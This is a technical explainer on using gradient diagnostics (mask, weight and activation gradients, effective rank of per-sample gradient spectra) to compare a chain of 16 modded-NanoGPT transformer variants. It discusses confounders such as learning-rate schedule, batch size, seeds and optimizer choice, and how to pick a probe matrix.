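# Gradient-Based Diagnostics for Comparing Transformer Architecture Variants

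## What a gradient measures inside a transformer

Gradient-based diagnostics use the derivatives of a neural network's error to measure what happens inside the network. At each step of training, the training program already computes these derivatives, which show how the error would change if each adjustable number in the network changed slightly. It then moves all the numbers in the direction that lowers the error. Researchers can record the same derivatives and compare them part by part to see what a design change did to the network.

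A transformer, the design behind current language models, takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs, at every position, a probability for each possible next token. Its *weights* are its adjustable numbers. Its *loss*, or error, is the average of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. An *architecture variant* is a transformer that differs from a reference model in a stated design choice, such as its attention pattern, normalization or residual connections.

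Suppose a team changes the attention pattern and the new variant reaches its target loss in fewer hours. The team can easily measure how many tokens of text the model needed and how many tokens per second the hardware processed. These numbers are enough to tell whether the model learned more from each token or only processed tokens faster, but not which part of the network now learns differently. Liu, Paquette and Sous (2026) studied this problem in *Spectral Lens*, using a chain of 16 small language-model variants from a public project for fast training. They found that runs of a single architecture reached the same loss at different batch sizes (the amount of text per weight update), yet the activity in their final layers spread over the available dimensions in clearly different ways, a difference that comparing losses alone would miss.

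### The parts of a transformer block

The model first turns each token into a vector of $d$ numbers, where $d$ is 768 in the baseline of Liu and colleagues. The vector then passes through a stack of blocks, twelve in that baseline, and each block adds its output to the vector. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) popularized the name *residual stream* for this running vector. At any depth, it is the sum of the original token vector and the outputs of all earlier layers. The paper describes layers as "reading" from the stream and "writing" to it, both of which are matrix multiplications.

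A block has two layers, an attention layer and an MLP (a small feed-forward network). In the row-vector notation of Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, the stream $x_i$ at position $i$ changes twice:

$$x_i^{\text{mid}} = x_i + \sum_h \text{Attn}_h(\hat{x}_{1}, \dots, \hat{x}_{i}), \qquad x_i^{\text{out}} = x_i^{\text{mid}} + \text{MLP}(\hat{x}_i^{\text{mid}})$$

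The hats stand for normalization. LayerNorm, the older kind, subtracts the mean of a vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift. RMSNorm skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square. Early transformers normalized the output of each layer; modern ones normalize its input, as in the formula. The derivative that flows back through the layer to the stream is divided by the same standard deviation or root mean square, so that part of the derivative is small where the stream has large entries.

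Attention is the only step that moves information between positions. An attention layer contains several *heads*, six in the baseline, and each head works in a smaller space of $d_h = 128$ dimensions. It multiplies the normalized stream by three matrices to get a query, a key and a value at every position:

$$q_i = \hat{x}_i W_Q, \qquad k_j = \hat{x}_j W_K, \qquad v_j = \hat{x}_j W_V$$

Each query and key are compared by a score, $s_{ij} = q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d_h}$. Softmax turns the scores for position $i$ into positive attention weights $\alpha_{ij}$ that sum to one. The head uses these weights to average the values, $z_i = \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij} v_j$, and the attention-output projection $W_O$ maps $z_i$ back into the stream. Code usually concatenates the six heads' vectors and multiplies them by a single large $W_O$. Elhage and colleagues point out that multiplying each head's vector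 by its own slice of this matrix and summing the results gives the same output, so each head adds to the stream separately. It therefore makes sense to score heads one at a time.

The MLP acts on each position separately. One matrix $W_{\text{in}}$ expands the stream into $m$ hidden values (typically $m = 4d$), a nonlinear function acts on each value, and a second matrix $W_{\text{out}}$ projects the result back down.

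| Matrix | Shape | Multiplies | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| $W_Q$, $W_K$ | $d \times d_h$ per head | normalized stream | read; together they set where a head attends |
| $W_V$ | $d \times d_h$ per head | normalized stream | read; sets what a head carries over |
| $W_O$ | $d_h \times d$ per head | gathered values | write |
| $W_{\text{in}}$ | $d \times m$ | normalized stream | read |
| $W_{\text{out}}$ | $m \times d$ | hidden values | write |

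After the last block, a final matrix converts the stream into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a softmax converts the scores into probabilities. A *component* here means any internal part that we can score separately, whether a weight matrix, a head, an MLP or a whole layer.

### Four things to differentiate by

If the loss $L$ depends on numbers $\theta_1, \dots, \theta_n$, its gradient $\nabla L$ is the list of partial derivatives $\partial L / \partial \theta_k$. For a small change $\delta$,

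$$L(\theta + \delta) \approx L(\theta) + \nabla L \cdot \delta$$

Most misuse of gradients comes from applying this formula to changes that are not small. Backpropagation computes gradients by applying the chain rule backwards from the loss. One forward and one backward pass give the derivative of the loss with respect to every weight and every intermediate value.

A gradient can be taken with respect to different variables. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (Kim, 2026) lists four: the input, an intermediate activation, a component mask and a block of parameters. The chain rule relates these gradients, but each measures sensitivity to a different variable. They are easy to confuse because people call all of them "the gradient".

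**Input gradients** are taken with respect to each input token's vector and indicate which tokens a particular output depends on. A common score for token $i$ is the length of its gradient vector, $\lVert \nabla_{x_i} f \rVert$, where $x_i$ is the token's vector and $f$ is the output. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, class this as feature attribution, which they distinguish from component attribution, where the scores are assigned to a model's internal parts. Input gradients are of little help for comparing architectures because they score tokens rather than parts of the model.

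An **activation** is any value computed during a run, such as the output $A_h$ of head $h$. Its gradient $\partial L / \partial A_h$ has the same shape as $A_h$ and gives the direction in which a small change to the head's output would raise the loss fastest for this text. The gradient alone does not measure the size of the head's output, so a head with $A_h$ near zero can still have a large activation gradient.

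**A mask.** Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, multiplied each head's output by a switch $\xi_h$, equal to 1 in normal use and 0 when the head is off. The derivative at $\xi_h = 1$ approximates the answer to a natural question: how much does the loss depend on this head being there? Since the head now contributes $\xi_h A_h$, the chain rule gives

$$I_h = \mathbb{E}_x \left| \frac{\partial L(x)}{\partial \xi_h} \right| = \mathbb{E}_x \left| \left\langle A_h(x), \frac{\partial L(x)}{\partial A_h(x)} \right\rangle \right|$$

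The angle brackets mean multiplying matching entries and adding the products. The result is *gradient times activation*, which for a switch of this kind equals the mask gradient. Michel and colleagues found the absolute value crucial, because without it examples with large positive and large negative derivatives cancel. *Importance Scoring of Transformer Attention Heads in Learning Tabular Data* (2026) still uses this measure, tracking it epoch by epoch during training, one mini-batch at a time. If the absolute value is taken only after summing over a batch, examples within that batch can still cancel, so its placement is worth checking.

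**The weights.** The parameter gradient $\nabla_W L$ shows how the loss would respond if training altered the matrix $W$, and therefore where training is now pushing. Its usual summary is the *gradient norm*, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, $\lVert \nabla_W L \rVert_F$. Bigger matrices have more entries to add up, so Ye (2026), in *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats*, divides by the square root of the parameter count $N_i$ of component $i$ and takes the mean over $B$ batches, with $L_b$ the loss on batch $b$:

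$$G_i = \frac{\lVert \nabla_{W_i} L_1 \rVert_F + \dots + \lVert \nabla_{W_i} L_B \rVert_F}{B \sqrt{N_i}}$$

Ye says explicitly that this measures sensitivity to changes in the parameters, not what a component contributes to the output. The gradient also isn't quite the same as the next update. Plain gradient descent steps along it, but most of the variants in *Spectral Lens* use an optimizer named Muon for their hidden matrices, which gives every direction present in the gradient matrix equal strength before taking the step.

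Weight gradients and activation gradients have a simple relation. For any matrix that maps inputs $x_i$ to outputs $y_i = x_i W$,

$$\nabla_W L = \sum_i x_i^{\top} \frac{\partial L}{\partial y_i}$$

so a weight gradient is large only where a strong input meets a sensitive output. Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025), in *Gradient Dynamics of Attention*, carry the chain rule through a whole attention head. Write $u_i$ for the gradient at the gathered vector $z_i$. The gradient at a value vector is then $\sum_i \alpha_{ij} u_i$, the error signals of all positions that attend to $j$, weighted by how much they attend. For the scores they obtain

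$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial s_{ij}} = \alpha_{ij} \Big( b_{ij} - \sum_k \alpha_{ik} b_{ik} \Big), \qquad b_{ij} = u_i \cdot v_j$$

Gradient descent lowers attention to positions whose values raise the loss more than average, and increases attention to positions whose values raise it less. Backpropagation then uses the derivatives with respect to the attention scores to compute the gradients for $W_Q$ and $W_K$.

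The second formula can give zero derivatives even for a head that the rest of the model relies on heavily. If a head puts all its attention on one token, one $\alpha_{ij}$ is 1 and the rest are 0, so every score derivative is exactly zero, and so are the gradients of $W_Q$ and $W_K$. These zeros mean only that a small change to the scores would not alter where the head attends.

### A two-weight example

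A numerical example with a two-weight component makes the differences easier to see. The component has a read weight $r$, a write weight $w$ and a mask $\xi$. For an input $x$, its output is $y = \xi r w x$, and the loss is $L = \tfrac{1}{2}(y - t)^2$ for a target $t$. With $x = 4$, $r = 1.5$, $w = 0.5$, $t = 2$ and $\xi = 1$, the output is 3, which is 1 above the target, and the loss is 0.5.

| Quantity | Calculation | Value |
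|---|---|---|
| Activation gradient, $\partial L / \partial y$ | $y - t$ | 1 |
| Weight gradient, $\partial L / \partial r$ | $(y - t)\,w x$ | 2 |
| Weight gradient, $\partial L / \partial w$ | $(y - t)\,r x$ | 6 |
| Input gradient, $\partial L / \partial x$ | $(y - t)\,r w$ | 0.75 |
| Mask gradient, $\partial L / \partial \xi$ | $(y - t)\,r w x$ | 3 |
| Change in loss on deletion ($\xi = 0$) | $2 - 0.5$ | 1.5 |

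That makes six different numbers for one small component. Multiplying a gradient by the value it belongs to makes some of them equal: $1.5 \times 2$ for the read weight, $0.5 \times 6$ for the write weight and $3 \times 1$ for the output all give 3, the mask gradient. The raw weight gradients can change even when the function doesn't. Halving $r$ and doubling $w$ would leave the output at 3 but change their gradients from 2 and 6 to 4 and 3. Kim uses this kind of same-function rewriting to test gradient scores.

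The change in loss predicted from the mask gradient can even have the opposite sign to the actual effect of deletion. In the toy component, the mask gradient is positive, so turning the component down a little lowers the loss, which reaches zero at $\xi = 2/3$, where the output hits the target. Full deletion is a step of $-1$ in $\xi$, for which linear extrapolation predicts a fall of 3, to a loss of $-2.5$. A squared error cannot be negative, and the actual loss rises by 1.5. The difference of 4.5 is the quadratic term $\tfrac{1}{2}y^2$, which a first derivative leaves out. *Entropy Meets Importance* (2025), a study of head pruning, gives an upper bound on the damage from masking heads that also has a first-order term, made of mask-gradient scores, and a quadratic term. It treats the first-order term as dominant when arguing for pruning by score, but in the toy component the quadratic term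 is larger.

A second training example has the same input but a target of 4. The output of 3 is now too low by 1, so the mask gradient for this example is $-3$. Averaged over both examples, the mask gradient and every weight gradient are zero. No small change to the component would reduce the mean loss, but deleting it would raise that loss from 0.5 to 5. In a well-trained model, gradients on single examples normally remain large while their average is close to zero. Averaging the absolute values of the per-example mask gradients, as Michel and colleagues do, gives 3.

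### Ablation, spectra and rank correlation

In *ablation*, the researcher removes or replaces a component's output, runs the model again and records the change in performance. Michel and colleagues replace a head's output with zeros. Ye does this too, and also runs *mean ablation*, which substitutes the component's average output over 50 batches. Ferrando and colleagues describe two other replacements, the component's output from a run on a different text and its output from a run on a noisy input. They warn that zeros and noise can push a model away from the activations it normally produces, in which case part of the measured damage comes from the replacement rather than the loss of the component.

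Ablating each of the 12-layer baseline's 72 heads and 12 MLPs separately takes 84 evaluations, while gradients can score all 84 components with one forward and backward pass per batch. Gradients are used to estimate the effects of ablation because they are faster. The same saving motivates attribution patching, which uses a gradient to approximate the effect of swapping in an activation from another run.

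A single norm doesn't show whether different examples produce gradients that point in the same direction. To measure this, Liu and colleagues compute the gradient of one matrix separately for each sample, one validation sequence at a time, stack the results as the rows of a new matrix, and take its *singular values*. The singular values $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots \ge 0$ of a matrix are the amounts by which it stretches space along certain perpendicular directions. Only $\sigma_1$ would be above zero if every sample produced the same gradient up to scale, while all the singular values would be equal if the samples' gradients were perpendicular and equally long.

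The ordinary rank of a matrix counts the singular values that are not zero, however tiny, which makes it nearly useless on noisy data. In 2007 Roy and Vetterli, in *The Effective Rank*, proposed a smoother count. Divide each singular value by their sum to get proportions $p_k$, take the entropy of those proportions, and exponentiate:

$$\text{erank} = \exp\Big( -\sum_k p_k \log p_k \Big), \qquad p_k = \frac{\sigma_k}{\sum_j \sigma_j}$$

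The effective rank lies between 1, when only one singular value is nonzero, and the ordinary rank, when all nonzero singular values are equal. Multiplying the matrix by a constant does not change it. Roy and Vetterli illustrate it with a 4×4 matrix whose rows grow more alike as a correlation parameter $\rho$ rises. The effective rank is 4 at $\rho = 0$, about 3.1 at $\rho = 0.5$ and about 1.5 at $\rho = 0.9$, while the ordinary rank stays at 4. Liu and colleagues instead apply the formula to the eigenvalues of an activation covariance matrix, which correspond to squared singular values. Squaring gives the larger values more weight, so effective ranks are comparable only if they are computed the same way. For example, singular values of 2 and 1 give an effective rank of 1.89, while their squares give 1.65.

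*Spearman rank correlation*, usually written $\rho$ or $\rho_S$, measures how far two scores put the same items in the same order. Replace each score by its rank and correlate the ranks. With $n$ items, no ties, and a difference $d_i$ between the two ranks of item $i$,

$$\rho_S = 1 - \frac{6 \sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2 - 1)}$$

A rank correlation of 1 means identical order, $-1$ means reversed order, and a value near 0 means that knowing one ranking doesn't help predict the other. Ye uses it to compare gradient and ablation rankings of the same 20 components. It depends only on order, so it suits scores that have different units. It is easy to read too much into the value when there are few items. With four items, swapping two neighbours lowers it from 1 to 0.8, and a random ordering has a 1 in 24 chance of scoring 1.

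## Setting up a fair comparison between variants

A model's gradients depend on its architecture, but also on the stage of training, the input text, the learning rate, the batch size, the optimizer and the random seed. Before attributing a difference between two variants to their design, a researcher has to hold these other factors equal or show that their effects are too small to matter. Some factors need only careful setup, but others require extra training runs, and a few cannot all be held equal at the same time.

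### The 16-variant chain

Liu and colleagues took their variants from modded-NanoGPT, a public competition. According to *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, entrants must reach a validation loss of 3.28 on FineWeb, a cleaned collection of web text, using eight H100 GPUs. Liu and colleagues arranged steps from the competition's record history in a chain. The chain starts with a model in the style of GPT-2 small, and each later variant keeps all the earlier changes.

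| | Variant | Change from the variant before | Parameters (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Baseline | GPT-2 style: learned position vectors, full attention, one matrix shared by input and output tokens | 124 |
| 2 | RoPE | Marks positions by rotating queries and keys | 124 |
| 3 | Muon | Muon replaces Adam for the hidden matrices | 124 |
| 4 | Untied | Separate input and output token matrices | 162 |
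| 5 | ValueMix | Mixes each layer's values with the previous layer's | 162 |
| 6 | U-Net | Skip connections across the stack | 162 |
| 7 | FixedWin | Local attention window; context grows from 1,024 to 65,536 tokens | 162 |
| 8 | FlexWin | Window widens during training | 162 |
| 9 | VTE | Extra token tables that feed the values | 626 |
| 10 | BetterWin | Split value tables, block-wise windows | 394 |
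| 11 | SparseV | Sparser, reusable value tables | 276 |
| 12 | TruncRoPE | Rotates only part of each head's dimensions | 276 |
| 13 | SoftCap | Bounds the output scores | 276 |
| 14 | FP8Head | 8-bit arithmetic in the output matrix | 276 |
| 15 | LSWA | Long windows in some layers, short in others | 276 |
| 16 | AttnScale | Rescales attention scores or selected learning rates | 276 |

The third step changes the optimizer and FP8Head changes the precision of the arithmetic, so not every step is architectural. The large jumps in parameter count, which could make the comparison look unfair, come from lookup tables with one row per token. Without these tables, every variant from the baseline to BetterWin has about 85 million weights.

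Liu and colleagues trained the full chain of variants only at 12 layers. To test whether their findings hold at larger sizes, they also trained a few variants with 36 layers (width 1,280) and 48 layers (width 1,600). The largest has 3.57 billion parameters. They trained the first four 12-layer variants on a 100-billion-token sample of FineWeb and the others on a 10-billion-token sample. The two samples have nearly identical statistics, but that comparison covers only the text, not models trained on it.

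The 12-layer comparisons use a target validation loss of 3.2, slightly stricter than the competition's. A variant's efficiency is the number of tokens it trains on before its first checkpoint at or below that loss.

### Which checkpoints to compare

Two variants rarely reach the same loss at the same point in training. Suppose variant A reaches a loss of 3.2 after 2.0 billion tokens and variant B after 1.6 billion. Both follow a schedule of 2.5 billion tokens, over which the learning rate falls linearly from its peak to zero.

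**Matched loss** compares A at 2.0 billion tokens with B at 1.6 billion. At these points, both models predict held-out text equally well on average, so neither has larger gradients merely because it is less trained. Liu and colleagues rely mainly on this alignment because it isolates internal differences between models with identical performance. However, the two models are at different points in their learning-rate schedules. A is 80% through its schedule and trains at 20% of the peak learning rate, while B is 64% through and trains at 36%.

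That mismatch can change gradient norms by itself, as Defazio (2025), in *Why Gradients Rapidly Increase Near the End of Training*, showed. Take a weight matrix $w$ whose output goes straight into a normalization. Scaling $w$ up or down changes nothing after the normalization, so the gradient $g$ has no component along $w$. Plain gradient descent with learning rate $\gamma$ and weight decay $\lambda$ (a small shrinkage of all weights at every step) then changes the squared length of the weights to

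$$\lVert w_{t+1} \rVert^2 = (1 - \lambda\gamma)^2 \lVert w_t \rVert^2 + \gamma^2 \lVert g_t \rVert^2$$

The weights stop growing or shrinking when the two sides balance. Dropping a negligible term in $\lambda^2$ gives

$$\frac{\lVert g \rVert}{\lVert w \rVert} = \sqrt{\frac{2\lambda}{\gamma}}$$

In the example, A's gradient-to-weight ratio would settle at $\sqrt{0.36/0.20} \approx 1.34$ times B's, with no architectural cause. This is only a guide, since the real ratio lags behind a falling learning rate and the version for Adam with weight decay uses differently weighted norms. The gradient norm more than doubled late in Defazio's 200-billion-token run of a 120-million-parameter model, but a 10-billion-token run was too short to show the effect. In *ScheduleFree+* (2026), the norm more than doubled during training at a weight decay of 0.05 and stayed steadier at 0.002. Effective rank is safer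 here than a raw norm because uniform rescaling doesn't change it.

**Matched tokens** compares both variants after 1.6 billion tokens. If they share a schedule, they are also at the same fraction of their peak learning rate. But A has not yet reached a loss of 3.2, so part of any difference in gradients may only reflect B being further along. This comparison suits forecasting, when the final loss is still unknown. Liu and colleagues measured activation spectra at a fixed early token budget and used them to rank the batch sizes of each 12-layer variant by the tokens they would eventually need. The mean rank correlation was 0.97, over at most six batch sizes per variant. Early losses are a poorer guide. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) found that the loss curves of two optimizers can cross several times as the learning rate decays.

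**Matched schedule fraction** compares models that are equally far through their planned training. For A and B it gives the same pairs as matched tokens because their budgets are equal, but it becomes useful when budgets differ. If B had a 2.0-billion-token schedule and still reached a loss of 3.2 at 1.6 billion tokens, it would be 80% of the way through, like A, and the comparison would match both loss and schedule position. Finding such a schedule takes a few extra runs, since a faster decay also changes when B reaches that loss.

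Equal loss does not guarantee equal ability, either. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu (2025) reports that some non-transformer designs reach low loss early through rapid memorization and then do badly at complex reasoning. A tokenizer that cuts text into longer pieces also changes the loss per token, so two models with different tokenizers can't be matched by per-token loss. The variants in the chain share a vocabulary.

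### Measuring before training

Measuring gradients at initialization avoids the alignment problem, because no model has trained yet. Training-free architecture search does this to screen many candidate designs with little compute. A typical method runs one batch through an untrained network and scores the network by summing the gradient norms, or the products of weights and gradients, over all its weights.

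Javaheripi, de Rosa and colleagues (2022), in *LiteTransformerSearch*, tested several such scores on 200 randomly chosen transformer language models, then trained each model fully. Every score had a rank correlation above 0.8 with final performance, but counting the parameters in the transformer layers, excluding the token embedding tables, reached 0.97. *ZeroLM* (Chen, Ding and colleagues, 2025) reports that existing scores often do worse than parameter counting on transformers, and *CoRA-NAS* (2026) concludes that no single score robustly beats it across different kinds of search space. One popular gradient score, Synflow, behaves essentially like a smooth parameter counter.

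These scores work mainly by detecting size, so they are a poor fit for the 12-layer chain, where the layers of most variants are the same size. They also miss any change that acts only during training, such as the Muon step, which leaves the untrained network and its gradients unchanged.

### The same text for every model

Gradients logged during training are computed on the current batch, which changes from step to step. *Relative Generalization Invariance of LLM Pretraining* (2026) splits the change in training loss between consecutive steps into the effect of the weight update and the difference in difficulty between the two batches. The difference in batch difficulty was around 50 times larger than the effect of the update. Measurements from two checkpoints on different batches could therefore differ mostly because of the text.

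Liu and colleagues avoid this by using a fixed pool of validation sequences for every checkpoint and run within a family of models. With 512 sequences and a 768 × 768 weight matrix, their table of per-sample gradients has 512 rows and 589,824 columns, about 1.2 gigabytes at 32-bit precision. The number of rows must stay the same across variants because it caps the rank, so 512 samples give at most 512 nonzero singular values.

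At FixedWin, the sequence length in this design jumps from 1,024 tokens to 65,536, so each row of the gradient table averages over 64 times as many tokens. If the tokens' gradients varied independently around a common mean, the random part of each row would shrink by a factor of eight while the shared part stayed the same. The rows would then look more alike, and the spectrum more concentrated, even if the model had not changed. Liu and colleagues report a shift in gradient concentration at this step and attribute it to the new attention pattern, but the longer sequences could also explain it. Measuring both variants on sequences of 1,024 tokens would help separate the two explanations and would take little extra work.

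### Learning rate and batch size

A learning rate that works well for one variant can work poorly for another. Wen and colleagues tuned only the learning rate in the widely copied GPT-3 training recipe for a 100-million-parameter model, and training became up to twice as fast. That speedup is as large as those claimed for many new optimizers. If a team tunes its new variant but leaves the baseline at inherited settings, any improvement it measures may come from the tuning rather than the architecture.

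Liu and colleagues tune the learning rate separately for each variant and batch size. They start from the competition's setting at the reference batch size and scale it in two ways, in proportion to the batch size and in proportion to its square root. They try five values around each result, from half to double. All candidates train for 50 million tokens, the better half continue to 150 million, and the better half of those continue to 500 million. The six batch sizes of a 12-layer variant need roughly forty candidate runs before the main experiment starts. Because the sweep stops at 500 million tokens, it may favour learning rates that do well early.

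Batch size needs the same care because it changes what the model learns on the way to a given loss. A batch gradient is an average over examples, and its random part shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the batch size. To compare runs that reached the same loss with different batch sizes, Liu and colleagues computed the covariance of each run's final-layer activations over the held-out pool, sorted its eigenvalues and divided them by their sum. They then fitted a power law to part of the spectrum,

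$$\tilde{\lambda}_j \propto j^{-\alpha}$$

where $\tilde{\lambda}_j$ is the share of variance along the $j$-th largest direction. A larger $\alpha$ means that the variance falls off more steeply. The spectra differed systematically between batch sizes, in the 12-layer variants and in the larger models. The same thing happened in a two-layer transformer that they trained on modular arithmetic, where smaller batches gave visibly steeper tails.

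This can happen at equal loss because the same total error can come from different mistakes. For example, a model might have to learn two features, each with a target value of 1, and have a loss equal to half the sum of the squared errors. One run has errors of 0.6 and 0.8 on the two features, and another has errors of 0.8 and 0.6. Both runs have a loss of 0.5 and a gradient norm of 1, but they have learned the features to different degrees and their gradients point in different directions.

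An untuned batch size can therefore be mistaken for an architectural effect. Suppose a new variant needs more memory, so the team halves the batch to fit it on the same hardware. The spectra of the two models then differ at equal loss, and the team attributes the difference to the new design, although the old one would also have shown it at half the batch size. Longer sequences can instead make the batch too large. Liu and colleagues cut the batch from 512 sequences to eight when the context grew at FixedWin, which kept each update at 524,288 tokens. With 512 sequences, each update would have covered 64 times as many.

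Even at equal batch sizes, a comparison may be unfair, because the best batch size may differ between variants. The ranking of optimizers, for example, can change with batch size. Dang, Wen and Malladi (2026), in *The Best Optimizer Depends on Batch Size*, compared five optimizers on the modded-NanoGPT optimization benchmark, retuning each one at every batch size. SOAP was best from 128,000 to 1 million tokens per update, but at 2 million Shampoo was best and SOAP fell to third. They also tested 216 rules for adjusting the settings of a Muon-based optimizer to larger batches in language modelling. The best rule kept the learning rate fixed and raised the weight decay in proportion to the batch size, but a different rule worked best in image classification.

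Liu and colleagues' sweep varies only the learning rate and keeps Adam's averaging constants fixed, so it cannot find a rule of that kind. *Small Batch Size Training for Language Models* (2025) reports that one of these constants, $\beta_2$, which sets how long the size of past gradients affects Adam's updates, needs to be much closer to 1 for small batches. With that correction, small batches performed at least as well as large ones. In the chain, small batches needed substantially more tokens to reach the target. Some of that increase, and some of the difference in spectra, may come from settings that were not retuned.

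The most convincing design is to train every variant at several batch sizes and check whether results differ more between variants than between batch sizes within one variant. With 16 variants and six batch sizes, this requires 96 tuned runs.

### Seeds and the optimizer

Two runs with identical settings still differ if they start from different random weights or read the data in a different order. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), the final losses of five 300-million-parameter models had a standard deviation of about 0.008 when both varied. Varying only one produced nearly as much spread. Muon beat Shampoo by 0.0035 at one batch size in the benchmark of Dang and colleagues. The two experiments used different amounts of data, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but confirming a gap that small takes repeated runs. Benchmark accuracy is noisier still, and Allen-Zhu found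 swings of 2–4% between runs of 1.3-billion-parameter models.

Matching the loss does not remove the variation between seeds. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, measured how much models that differ only in their seed disagree about the next token over the course of training. The models' predictions first converged sharply, then diverged, and then slowly converged again. The smaller models never completed that last phase.

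Liu and colleagues ran one seed control, with three seeds of FlexWin at batch size 16. At step 3,000, the three runs had nearly identical activation and gradient spectra, which differed much less than the spectra of different batch sizes. This is good evidence that the batch-size effect is real in this configuration, but weaker support for comparisons between neighbouring variants late in the chain, where the spectra differ less and no variant has a seed control.

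The optimizer is another confounder because it changes at the third step of the chain. *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This* (2025) argues that different optimizers can lead the same network to qualitatively different solutions. Comparing either of the first two variants with a later one therefore mixes the effects of the design change and the optimizer change.

To check that the batch-size effect was not specific to Muon, Liu and colleagues also trained the LSWA variant with Adam. The batch sizes still produced different activation spectra, though the separation was stronger under Muon. They attribute this to how the optimizers handle small-batch gradients, which contain many directions that are mostly noise. Muon gives these directions the same strength as the informative ones, while Adam rescales each entry of the matrix separately. The experiment supports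 the claim that the effect exists under both optimizers, but how much stronger it is under Muon is less certain, because the Adam runs kept all of Muon's settings except the learning rate for the hidden matrices. Wen and colleagues found that even similar optimizers can need very different settings, such as a weight decay of about 0.6 for Lion and 0.1 for AdamW.

### What a cumulative chain cannot show

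Each step of the chain measures a change on top of all the earlier ones. SoftCap, for instance, was added to a model that already had Muon, local windows and value tables. The chain cannot show how SoftCap would affect the baseline, or whether removing it would make the final model worse.

Such interactions can be large. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) measured how much computation several modern training choices save in small transformers. They undid four of these choices one at a time and multiplied the savings, which predicted a combined factor of 3.55. Undoing all four at once gave a factor of only 1.33, or 2.7 when read from individual training curves instead of fitted trends. They compare this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car, where it may run far worse than in the original because nothing around it fits. These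 experiments measured efficiency, and nobody has shown that the effects of such choices on gradient spectra interact as strongly, but there is no reason to assume that those effects simply add up.

Testing every combination of the 15 changes would take $2^{15} = 32{,}768$ models. Checking a single pair is much cheaper. The chain already contains a model without changes $P$ and $Q$, one with $P$, and one with both, so one more run, with $Q$ alone, completes the set. For any measurement $f$, the interaction is

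$$\big[f(P, Q) - f(P)\big] - \big[f(Q) - f(\text{neither})\big]$$

and it is zero if $Q$ has the same effect with and without $P$. Some pairs do not allow this test. SparseV thins out the value tables that VTE introduced, so it has no meaning in a model without them.

A step may also include changes that its name doesn't mention, because many competition records combine several improvements. The record behind the U-Net step also doubled the learning rate, and the record behind SparseV also removed an attention layer. If a variant inherits these extra changes, its gradients reflect all of them together, and attributing an effect to any one change requires a run that separates it from the others.

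## Choosing which component to probe

A gradient comparison needs a probe, the component whose gradient the researcher records in every variant. The blocks of the 12-layer baseline contain 72 weight matrices, and the researcher can reach different conclusions about the same design change depending on which matrix they probe.

A probe can be stable in three senses. It has a *constant role* if it exists in every variant and does the same job in each. It is *repeatable* if training the same variant from another random seed gives nearly the same measurement. It supports a *robust conclusion* if another reasonable probe would have led to the same verdict about the variants. A probe can have one of these properties and lack the others. For example, if every head in a layer puts all its attention on one token, the gradients of the layer's query and key matrices are zero for every seed, so the measurement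 is perfectly repeatable but almost useless.

### The case for the attention-output projection

Liu and colleagues measure gradient spectra at $W_O$ of the last attention block throughout the chain of 16 variants, for two reasons. First, the gradient of $W_O$ describes how training is changing what attention adds to the residual stream, which complements the activation spectrum's description of what the stream contains. Second, $W_O$ has the same role in all 16 variants, because every head's output has to pass through it to reach the stream.

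The value matrix does not keep its role. In the baseline, $W_V$ alone produces the values that a head carries over. ValueMix blends them with the previous layer's values, using a learned weight $\lambda$:

$$v_j = (1-\lambda)\,\hat{x}_j W_V + \lambda\, v_j^{\text{prev}}$$

By the chain rule, the gradient of $W_V$ in the last block is multiplied by $1-\lambda$, so at $\lambda = 0.5$ it is half as large for the same error signal. VTE later adds values from a lookup table, which can learn part of what $W_V$ had to learn before.

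Query and key matrices change role when the attention window changes. In the baseline, a query attends to all earlier tokens, but after FixedWin it attends only to nearby tokens in the same document, so its gradient sums over a different set of positions. Liu and colleagues also name FlexWin and LSWA as examples. Among the other changes on their list, the RoPE step starts normalizing queries and keys, so multiplying $W_Q$ by a constant no longer affects the output. TruncRoPE changes which dimensions encode position, and AttnScale can rescale the attention scores.

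So $W_O$ is a consistent place to measure, but its gradient still responds to changes elsewhere:

$$\nabla_{W_O} L = \sum_i z_i^{\top} \delta_i$$

Here $z_i$ holds the gathered vectors of all heads at position $i$, and $\delta_i$ is the derivative of the loss with respect to the attention layer's output there. New attention windows and value tables change $z_i$. In the last block, $\delta_i$ backpropagates through one MLP and the output matrix, so Untied and SoftCap change $\delta_i$ too. If the $W_O$ spectrum shifts between two variants, the cause can be a change in either $z_i$ or $\delta_i$.

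Liu and colleagues overstate what this gradient measures when they also describe it as a summary of the attention layer's net contribution to the stream. *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs* (2025) points out that $W_O$ can make the contributions of different heads cancel. Suppose two heads each gather the value 5, and $W_O$ multiplies one by 1 and the other by $-1$. The layer then adds zero to the stream, but if $\delta = 0.2$, each of the two weights still has a gradient of $5 \times 0.2 = 1$. Scaling $W_V$ up and $W_O$ down by the same factor also changes the gradient, although the output stays the same.

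### How far the robustness check reaches

Liu and colleagues report that the variants fall into the same groups when other probes are used. Their evidence is a comparison of the query, value, attention-output and MLP-output matrices in the last block of one variant, BetterWin, at batch size 8. The matrices differ in concentration, and their effective ranks follow different paths during training.

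Measuring all four matrices in FixedWin alone cannot establish that the grouping would stay the same with a different probe, because the grouping classifies steps between variants. A step counts as gradient-led, for instance, when the gradient spectrum changes clearly while the final activation spectrum stays about the same. If the effective rank of the $W_O$ gradients fell from 60 to 40 between U-Net and FixedWin, while that of the MLP-output gradients went from 45 to 44, a researcher who probed $W_O$ would call the step gradient-led, but one who probed the MLP output would not.

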